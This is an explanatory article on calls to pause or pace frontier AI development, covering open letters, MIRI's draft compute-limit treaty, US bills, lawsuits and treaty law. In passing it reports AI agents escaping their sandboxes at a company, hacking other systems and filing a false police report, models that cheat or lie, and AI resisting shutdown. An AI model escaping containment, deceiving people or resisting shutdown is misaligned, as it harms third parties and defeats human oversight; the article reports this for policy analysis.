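# Calls to pause AI development until the world agrees on rules, and how they relate to international AI governance

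## What is being asked for, and of whom

Calls to pause AI development are public appeals to halt, slow or limit work on the most advanced AI until there are rules to govern it. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale technological risks, published the best-known appeal, an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their largest systems for six months. Scientists, campaigners, religious leaders, legislators and employees of the AI companies have since made their own appeals. Some want a full stop, while others want only the ability to slow down if necessary.

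Most of those calling for a pause believe that rules should be in place before the next large step in capability, and that the rules have to be international, because a company or country that stops alone gives up its lead to whoever carries on. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, July 2026) describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain if all held back, but each does better individually by going ahead. A call to pause is therefore usually also a call for international AI governance, meaning the agreements and institutions through which states set common rules for the technology.

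### Statements, polls and government positions

Reports on this subject often group together signed statements, opinion polls and government positions, which are evidence of different things. A signed statement shows what its signers are willing to endorse publicly. A poll estimates what a population thinks, and the estimate depends heavily on the question asked. A government's position is what a state has voted for, signed or made law, and of the three, only this can directly create rules that companies must obey.

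Signatures on an appeal are easy to confuse with poll results or government commitments. The Future of Life Institute's press release for its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, puts the signatures and a poll in the same headline. Many signers of such appeals once held high office, but former leaders cannot commit their countries to anything. Former presidents and prime ministers joined Nobel laureates and AI leaders in The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), a declaration addressed to governments worldwide.

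Serving politicians can also make such calls without speaking for their governments. In September 2026 the lead sponsors of three US state laws on AI safety urged AI companies to pace their work together, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). The New York State Assembly hosts the text on its website, but the statement comes from a few legislators, not from any state. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that he had been discussing the need for a slowdown with the White House, but this did not mean that the US government had adopted a policy.

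### The main terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The research organisation Epoch AI uses a stricter test for its database of models, counting a model as frontier only if it ranked in the top five by training compute at release. Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system, counted in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. It matters to this debate because regulators can measure it before anyone knows what a new system can do, and because, as Epoch AI notes, it is a useful proxy for capability. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations, to identify models that may pose "systemic risks".

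Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several leading companies have made building it their stated goal.

The proposals fall under five terms. A *pause*, or moratorium, is a temporary stop to developing AI above some level, which ends after a set time or once stated conditions are met. The 2023 open letter is the usual example. A *prohibition* has no end date, though its supporters may name conditions for lifting it. The Statement on Superintelligence, as reprinted by the Center for AI Safety, requires "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in".

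*Pacing* means deliberately limiting the speed of development without necessarily stopping it. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, arguing that society "may need the option to buy time" (text reproduced in Zvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They did not ask any company to slow down at that point (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

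A *red line* bans a specific use or behaviour of AI, whatever its benefits, but does not restrict other AI development. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urged governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits by the end of 2026, according to its release *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025).

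A *global ethical framework* is a set of moral principles for AI that countries jointly accept, whether or not it is legally binding. One already exists, the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. It sets out values and principles, and the policy areas where states should apply them.

The same person can hold more than one of these positions. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, signed both the 2023 call for a six-month pause and the 2025 call for an open-ended prohibition.

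### The open letter of March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model available to the public, in mid-March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated about a week later. The institute's staff drafted it in consultation with Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-governmental organisations. The other signers did not help draft it.

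The signers argued that AI companies were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control". They asked whether society should let machines flood it with propaganda, automate away all jobs, or one day replace people, and said unelected technology leaders should not make these decisions. They also cited OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit the growth of compute. The signers said that point had already come.

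"Pause Giant AI Experiments" asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Other AI research could continue, and existing products could stay on the market.

The signers wanted labs and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols for advanced AI design and development. Outside experts would audit compliance, and any system built under the protocols was to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a phrase from criminal law that the signers gave no test for meeting. At the same time, they wanted developers to work with policymakers on new regulatory authorities for AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of compute, watermarks to help tell real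 content from synthetic, an auditing and certification system, legal liability for harm caused by AI, public funding for safety research, and institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption they expected.

Two weaknesses in the letter showed within days. First, it did not say how to measure whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4". In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute suggested a threshold of training compute but gave no figure. Second, six months was too short for the pause's purpose. The institute said other countries could not catch up in that time, but it also conceded that the necessary coordination would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Each answer is reasonable on its own, but together they imply that the pause would be safe for the leading countries only because it was too short to complete the coordination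 it was meant to allow.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signers at the launch, and the total reached 27,565 by early May and more than 30,000 within a year. Besides Bengio, Russell and Wozniak, the signers included Elon Musk, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu, the physicist John Hopfield, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Some early names were false because the letter leaked before its release and pranksters added people who had not agreed to sign. The institute said it then checked the names at the top of the list. It also acknowledged that not all the real signers agreed with every line. The institute's published selection of prominent signers includes three researchers from Google's DeepMind but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the letter was largely an appeal from outsiders to the leading developers.

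No pause followed. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he presented this as the company's existing plan and complained that the letter lacked technical detail. In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said he had never expected an immediate pause. He had mainly wanted people to feel safe asking whether development should slow, and by that standard he thought the letter an overwhelming success. He pointed to Senate hearings and to a poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted "some kind of pause". The institute's answers of March 2023 had set a more ambitious goal, describing a pause by the competing companies as the institute's "central hope".

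When the six months ran out in September 2023, the Future of Life Institute moved from asking companies to stop to asking governments for new laws. These would require large concentrations of computing power to be registered and powerful systems to be audited, and would license developers only if they proved their systems safe. A year after the letter, the institute's executive director wrote in *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) that the companies had if anything sped up, but credited governments with more progress. US President Joe Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results, 28 countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at a summit in Britain, and the European Parliament had passed the AI Act. None of these measures required a developer to stop training. It is hard to say how far the letter caused them, since GPT-4 was also alarming legislators in the same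 months.

A pause would have to interrupt much more AI development now than in 2023. GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* lists over 30 at that scale. A limit set at the level of GPT-4 would have affected a handful of companies in 2023, but today it would cover models well behind the frontier. Spending has also grown. According to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

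Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's director-general, also responded to the letter about a week after its date. She did not endorse a pause. She said that UNESCO's Recommendation already set the right framework and that it was "high time to implement the strategies and regulations at national level", as Fox News reported. All 193 member states had adopted the Recommendation in 2021, but sixteen months later she was still asking them to act on it. This raises the question of what a state commits to when it accepts an international text.

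### How an international commitment comes to bind

Whether a declaration is legally binding depends on whether the parties intended to create legal rights and duties, not on its title. The 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, while the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment is not. Governments often choose the word "declaration" because they want to state aspirations without creating obligations, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*. Principles and declarations that states endorse without intending to create legal rights and duties are known as soft law, and UNESCO's Recommendation is an example.

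A treaty is a written agreement between states, or between states and international organisations, that binds its parties under international law. Negotiators usually adopt a text first, and governments then sign it. If the treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet bind a state to it. The signature shows a willingness to continue, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* puts it, and carries a duty of good faith not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. A state consents to be bound when it ratifies the treaty. The period between signature and ratification gives its government time to win approval at home and pass the laws it needs.

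A state that has ratified a treaty may still have to wait for it to take effect, because most treaties with many parties enter into force only after a fixed number of states have consented. Sometimes those states must include ones of a particular kind. Once in force, a treaty binds only the states that have consented to it. A state may also attach a reservation, which excludes or changes some provisions as they apply to that state, unless the treaty forbids this.

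The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence shows how long international agreement can take. The Council, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed that day. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). But in October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed only one ratification, by the EU. The EU had taken twenty months to go from signature to consent.

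The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. It enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month period after that condition is met (Council of Europe, 2025). The EU's ratification counts toward the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. Four more parties must therefore ratify, at least three of them member states. Even if all four had ratified in the first week of December 2026, the convention would not bind anyone until April 2027.

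The last step is for each government to pass domestic laws that bind companies, because a treaty puts duties on states, while private companies build nearly all frontier AI. When the EU ratified the convention, it declared that it would use its AI Act to apply the convention to private companies. A treaty to pause AI would need similar laws in every country with a frontier developer.

Countries can adopt soft law much faster than binding law. UNESCO's Recommendation had the support of 193 states on the day it was adopted, though it doesn't legally bind any of them. So a pause "until the world agrees on rules" could last months or many years, depending on whether agreement means a declaration, a treaty in force, or domestic laws that inspectors can enforce.

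People hold five positions on these choices. Some would halt the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Others, including many who work at the AI companies, would build the means to slow down together but use them only if needed. UNESCO and some religious leaders put shared ethical principles first and want countries to apply them. Supporters of red lines want governments to ban a short list of uses and behaviours and let other development continue. Opponents of a pause think stopping would do more harm than good, and want to deal with the risks while development continues.

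## Halt development until it is shown safe and the public agrees

Supporters of a halt fear a mistake that nobody could undo. Engineers have usually made new technologies safer by learning from accidents, which works only if people survive the accidents. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the most detailed plan for a halt, a draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. They accept that people could probably survive AI-assisted wars, cyberattacks, biological weapons and police states, but do not think people could recover from an AI capable enough to take power from them permanently. Such a system might kill everyone deliberately, or as a side effect of pursuing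 some other goal.

The argument does not require certainty about this outcome. Many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%, according to Scher and colleagues, who consider even that figure unacceptable. They point out that the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. But the 10% figure rests on personal judgement, because there are no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate the risk. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, a minority (38%) gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can still favour a halt, but the downsides of halting then matter more.

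No developer can yet show that it could control such a system. An AI model's behaviour depends on hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers, known as weights, which are set during training rather than written by programmers. Nobody can reliably work out from the weights how the model will act in a new situation. Users can still coax models into producing what developers tried to prevent, and models sometimes cheat at tasks or lie. Scher and colleagues argue that if companies cannot solve these easier problems, they are not on course to solve alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend) for a system smarter than its makers.

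Events in 2026 strengthened this part of the case. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by four nonprofits against five AI companies, describes how hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) got out of their protected environments at OpenAI in July. They reached the open internet and hacked another company's platform, and OpenAI found out days later. According to the complaint, several companies were later investigating thousands of similar events, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. These incidents show that containment has already failed at companies with strong reasons to make it work, though they did limited damage and do not show that a more capable system would try to seize power.

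Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to come before there is proof of danger, because developers cannot predict which capabilities a new model will have before they train it. A company could therefore build a catastrophic system without knowing it. Governments would then have to control everything people did with the system as well as any further training, and if the developer had published the weights, nobody could recall them. This is a serious reason for caution, but people could have given it at any point since GPT-4, and no model generation since then has caused a permanent loss of control. Supporters can reply that safe results with weaker systems are little evidence about the safety of much stronger ones.

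The people who bear the risk have also not agreed to it. "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK," Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, says in Hardin's press release for the Statement on Superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, between one and ten people would control it. The objection from consent holds even if a disaster is unlikely, because people can reasonably object when a private company imposes a small risk of death on them for its own gain. It also applies to a halt, which would delay medical and economic benefits for people who never agreed to wait.

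### What the different calls would stop

The one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and there is public buy-in. More than 800 people had signed when the Future of Life Institute released it on 22 October 2025, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The total later reached tens of thousands.

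The statement's signers are unusually varied. They include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed, as did the evangelical leader Walter Kim, a papal adviser on AI and Prince Harry. Hardin names no chief executive of a frontier AI company among them. The range of signers suggests that worry about superintelligence crosses party lines, at least among public figures. It is weaker evidence that they would support the same law, because the one-sentence statement leaves out the details a law would have to specify.

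Russell reads the Statement as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", given that the developers themselves see a significant chance of human extinction. On this reading, developers would have to show that superintelligence is safe, much as a drug company must before it can sell a medicine, instead of critics having to show that it is dangerous. This describes the first condition fairly but leaves out the second, public support. A developer could prove a system safe and still have to wait for the public to want it. Until both conditions are met, the practical effect is also a ban.

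The signers want other AI work to continue, favouring what Hardin describes as controllable tools for specific problems in health, energy and education. A coalition of more than 60 civil society organisations and experts went much further on 29 September 2026, calling for an immediate global moratorium on frontier AI in general (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reprints the text. Many of the groups work on digital rights, labour rights or racial and gender justice. The coalition mentions the threat to human existence but puts more weight on harms it says are already happening, such as mass fraud, surveillance, the loss of entry-level jobs and the concentration of wealth.

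The coalition wants governments to ban the development, financing and sale of frontier models immediately and start negotiating a binding agreement. It wants companies to stop developing, deploying and selling the models, and investors to stop funding them and disclose how much they have at stake. The 2023 letter did not ask companies to withdraw existing products. The coalition defines frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models with the potential to cause severe or widespread harm. It gives no compute threshold or other measure, so a regulator could apply the definition to chatbots that hundreds of millions of people already use.

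The moratorium would last until five conditions hold, as Media Rights Agenda records:

- Independent assessors certify advanced models before release, against internationally agreed standards for safety and human rights.
- Companies disclose their spending on safety, serious incidents and failed tests.
- Companies have a legal duty to prevent harm to people and the environment, and their executives face civil and criminal liability.
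- Governments prohibit systems that nobody can reliably control, including AI that improves itself faster than people can contain it.
- Strict controls apply to AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

PauseAI, a campaign group that the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023, has called for a halt for longer than either coalition. It wants a temporary pause on training the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee the rules. Developers could train a general system only if they could guarantee its safety, and release it only after establishing that it had no dangerous capabilities. Meindertsma called the 2023 Bletchley Declaration a small first step and argued for binding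 treaties. He cited as precedents the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the international ban on blinding laser weapons. The group has protested outside OpenAI's headquarters, and it held protests in thirteen countries in May 2024 before an AI summit in Seoul.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a US law, summarised in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that would permanently ban any person or organisation from developing or deploying superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI development. The pause would end once a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency, advised by a board of AI experts, would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities, supervise the removal of capabilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the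 destruction of any superintelligence.

Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements and use tools such as export controls to stop superintelligence anywhere in the world. But the US ban would take effect whether or not other countries joined. Scher and colleagues, who want a global halt, estimate that a US pause alone might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

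The bill defines superintelligence unusually broadly, as any AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Matching people is a much lower bar than outperforming them at nearly everything, and a court could plausibly find that some current models already meet it. If so, the permanent ban would cover products now on sale, and the agency's duty to destroy superintelligence might apply to them too.

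Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They rely on an existing statute, California's Unfair Competition Law, which broadly prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices they call unlawful include the pursuit of superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better versions of themselves.

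Much of Irreplaceable Education Fund's complaint consists of the companies' own warnings. Dario Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%, and Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. These statements make it hard for the companies to argue that the danger is imaginary, but the plaintiffs still have to prove that AI development is an unlawful business practice. According to Bot Mutiny, no court had ruled and no defendant had responded as of the day after the filing. Even a complete victory would bind only the five companies, leaving developers in China and elsewhere free to continue.

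| Proposal | What would stop | For how long | Who would decide to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in | Not specified |
| Civil society moratorium | Development, deployment, financing and sale of frontier AI | Until five conditions hold | Not specified, though independent regulators would certify each model |
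| PauseAI | Training of the most powerful general AI | Until developers can guarantee safety and there is democratic control | Presumably a new international agency |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence, and other advanced AI development | Permanently for superintelligence; until the new agency has rules and reviews in place for the rest | Congress for the ban, the agency for the pause |
| Public Citizen lawsuit | New models from five companies | As long as a court order lasted | California courts |

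The civil society groups propose the widest halts in this table, but not the longest. Companies and governments could meet several of the groups' conditions within a few years by passing laws and setting up regulators. The Statement would leave most AI development alone but could block superintelligence for generations. Someone who wants companies to face proper regulation might therefore support the civil society groups' proposals and oppose the Statement, while someone who fears extinction but likes today's AI might do the reverse.

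### The terms of MIRI's draft treaty

None of these calls explains how a worldwide halt would work from day to day. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft partly to show what the prohibition in the Statement could look like in practice. The draft has fifteen articles, and they describe many of its numbers as best guesses for negotiators to revise.

The United States and China would join first. The authors consider both essential because most frontier development takes place there. They estimate that a halt by those two alone would last perhaps a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up, so the two would then have to bring in nearly everyone else. Members could own and use large numbers of AI chips under supervision, while countries outside the agreement could not buy them. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other powers, and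 each would have a veto. A technical body under the council would update the rules. Its director could change a threshold immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced AI chips come from, would accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does for nuclear material.

The central rule limits the compute used in training, which Scher and colleagues treat as a stand-in for what a system can do.

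| Compute used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer reports its code, data and planned compute in advance, uses only approved techniques, and needs written permission from US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, unless the technical body grants an exemption |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

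The upper limit is very low by current standards. It is a tenth of the EU AI Act's threshold, which GPT-4 had already passed in 2023. DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times what the draft would allow. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using these models, partly because many developers had published the weights and no government could take them back. The fourth rule is meant to stop anyone from making them much stronger.

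Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach the lower limit of 10^22 FLOP in about a week. A university lab or small company that wanted to run them for two weeks would need permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector.

The rules on chips follow from the same calculation. Scher and colleagues assume that each H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, so sixteen of them would need two years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24 FLOP. They would therefore let people keep up to sixteen H100s' worth of computing power without supervision. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, every larger cluster would have to be in a facility that its government had declared to the technical body. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working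 until inspectors had certified their destruction.

Owners could keep their chips, and many large data centres could stay where they are. Factories could continue making AI chips as long as inspectors could track each one from production to installation, though the council could cap the total. Inspectors, cameras, power readings and controls built into the chips would help check that nobody used them for forbidden training.

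If the chips are left in existence, a government could openly break the agreement and cross the line before anyone had time to object. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could carry out 10^24 operations in under three hours, although building a superintelligence would presumably take much longer. The time between breaking an agreement and gaining the dangerous capability is called the breakout time. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could extend it to a decade or more, according to Scher and colleagues. They chose to keep both because they did not think the extra time was clearly worth losing the benefits of existing AI.

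The limits on research are probably the hardest part of the draft to accept. Better algorithms let developers achieve the same result with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take only 10^22 in a little over four years. That is below the level that needs any approval, and someone with sixteen chips could train it in a week. Single discoveries can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

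The draft would therefore restrict work on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to forbid, and the restrictions could grow to cover approaches entirely unlike today's AI. Members could not fund, publish or teach forbidden research. They would track where former AI researchers worked, and American and Chinese officials could interview those researchers.

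Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but say they see no way to stop superintelligence without them. They point to US law on nuclear weapons, which since 1946 has treated certain information as secret from the moment anyone creates it. That precedent is legally uncertain. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule violates freedom of speech. Algorithms are also much more widely known than bomb designs were in 1946. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies, and that millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

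Ordinary users might notice little at first, because they could still use the chatbots available when the agreement began. Developers could go on making specialised systems for purposes such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, and the technical body could exempt safe uses, including self-driving cars, from the compute limits. But general models would stop improving. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would also give up its technological lead, that inspections might expose secrets, and that industry and financial markets would suffer. They add that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but they think a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule.

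A country could leave after giving twelve months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and the equipment for making more. If a country that had left or never joined tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes, and the other members would agree not to retaliate.

### What the authors concede

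Scher and colleagues say that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and they present their draft as a long-term goal. In mid-2025, neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to stop. Scher and colleagues also outline a gradual route to the agreement. The two governments would start with a joint declaration and secure lines of communication, then tell each other about their largest training runs, and only later test inspections and negotiate binding limits. Many people who oppose a halt could support the early steps.

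Delay would also weaken the plan. The thresholds reflect the algorithms of 2025, and the authors believed the agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon. They warned that if governments waited, chips would spread more widely and monitoring might become impossible. Their most important assumption concerned automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not seem able to contribute much to it. They wrote that if models could, limits on training would not be enough, and inspectors would also have to monitor what people used finished models for, which is harder and more intrusive.

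That assumption now looks doubtful. By November 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund's complaint could cite the companies' own statements that they were rapidly approaching the point at which AI improves itself without human help. The draft would let people keep running every model that existed on the day it took effect. If some of those models can discover better algorithms, a government could fully obey the limits on training while its AI systems continued the forbidden research.

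### Who could end the halt

A halt with conditions needs someone to judge whether developers have met them. The Statement requires "broad scientific consensus" but does not specify which scientists count or how many must agree. Most of the researchers who know frontier systems best work for companies that would profit from a favourable verdict, but excluding them would leave out much of the relevant expertise. Surveys could measure opinion in the wider field. In 2023, 38% of researchers surveyed saw at least a 10% chance of disaster. If that share fell to 20% or to 2%, the Statement would give no way to tell whether scientists had reached a consensus.

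The evidence needed to lift a halt may also be hard to gather while the halt is in force. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift it once alignment research had years of success, experts agreed that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls existed against misuse. A single, internationally monitored project would then proceed cautiously. But Scher and colleagues also expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. Under the limits they propose, researchers would test their methods on much weaker systems, where those problems might never arise, so years of success might not show that the methods work on superintelligence.

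Yoshua Bengio suggests a way around this in Hardin's release, where he argues that scientists must work out how to design AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". A theory explaining why a design would stay safe as it became more capable could meet the first condition, because scientists would not have to rely on trial and error and other experts could check the reasoning before anyone built the system. Nobody has such a theory yet, and Scher and colleagues expect that a halt might have to last decades. They think even five years could reduce the risk substantially, but would not count on that being enough. PauseAI is stricter still and demands a guarantee, which regulators do not ask for even from aircraft manufacturers.

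"Strong public buy-in" is easier to measure but harder to define. The Statement does not specify whether the public means one country's citizens or the world's. The institute published a poll of Americans alongside it, but an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger people everywhere. Polls, referendums and parliamentary votes could give different answers, and in countries without free elections it would be hard to know what people thought. Public support could also change quickly. It might rise if people believed superintelligence would cure diseases, or fall after an accident. A single democracy could meet the condition through a vote in its elected legislature, but no procedure exists for meeting it worldwide.

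Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a later Congress could repeal the ban with or without a scientific consensus. MIRI's draft agreement has no end date, and its articles include none of the conditions its authors suggest for lifting the halt. Those conditions also leave out public consent, which is one of the Statement's two requirements. As long as the agreement's council had only its two founding members, the United States and China, either could keep the halt in place indefinitely by refusing to change it. Together, they could raise the limit of 10^24 FLOP to any level without a vote by any other country.

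## Build the means to slow down together, then use them if needed

Many people who build frontier AI share the fear of losing control of it but do not want to halt development now. They argue that if one company stops alone, its competitors will overtake it, and the least cautious of them may end up in the lead. All the leading developers, whatever their country, would have to slow down together, and each would need a way to check that the others had done so. No such arrangement exists, so they want to build one now and use it if the need arises. This position took shape within about six months in 2026, mostly inside the AI companies.

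### Why automated research is the trigger

In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark warned in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that recursive self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Until recently, people did all AI development, so progress was limited by how fast researchers could write code, run experiments and interpret the results. AI systems that did this work themselves would remove that limit, and each improved model would speed up work on the next. Favaro and Clark expect the pace would then depend on a company's compute, while people mostly checked the results. Checking is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, where its model Claude had written more than 80% of new code by May 2026.

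Anthropic also tests how well its models do research. In one test, Claude has to speed up a program that trains a small AI model as much as it can. In May 2025, Anthropic's best model made the program about three times faster, and in April 2026 its best model made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision in a week. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of compute.

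The models were weaker at deciding what to work on. People chose the supervision problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Anthropic also looked at moments when its researchers were choosing their next step. The best model suggested something better 64% of the time when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, but only about 20% of the time when the researcher had chosen well. Futurism reported that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called the June report a "bait and switch" that showed only faster coding under human control. That was a reasonable reading of much of the evidence in June. By September, however, Dario Amodei was writing that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

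The economist Li Gan has modelled how sharp this acceleration could be. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, measures capability, F, on a scale from 0, where AI automates the engineering of AI systems, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × √R

where R is the compute spent on research and φ(F) is how productive research is with a model at level F. Gan assumes that this productivity rises tenfold between 0 and 1, and that compute doubles every six months. By the end, capability is growing about 28 times as fast as at the start. The whole climb takes 18 months, of which the first half of the scale takes about 15 and the second half only three.

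These figures describe a scenario, not measurements, and the 18 months is the forecasters' judgement. A slower start would give everyone more time. But the shape of the curve explains why supporters want to build the means to slow down in advance. If governments started negotiating when AI was halfway up Gan's scale, they would have three months to finish, whereas the EU took twenty months just to ratify the Council of Europe's convention.

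### From an option to a petition

Favaro and Clark wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. They said that several well-funded developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions, and that each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The parties would also need to agree on what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would judge. Anthropic expected that it would slow down or pause if the means of verification existed and the other frontier developers verifiably did the same.

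Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, described this as urging a global pause, but Anthropic had not asked anyone to stop yet, and it did not offer to stop first. Favaro and Clark wrote that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who was leading.

The "Pacing the Frontier" statement of 28 July asked the US government to help develop the tools for pacing. It did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted.

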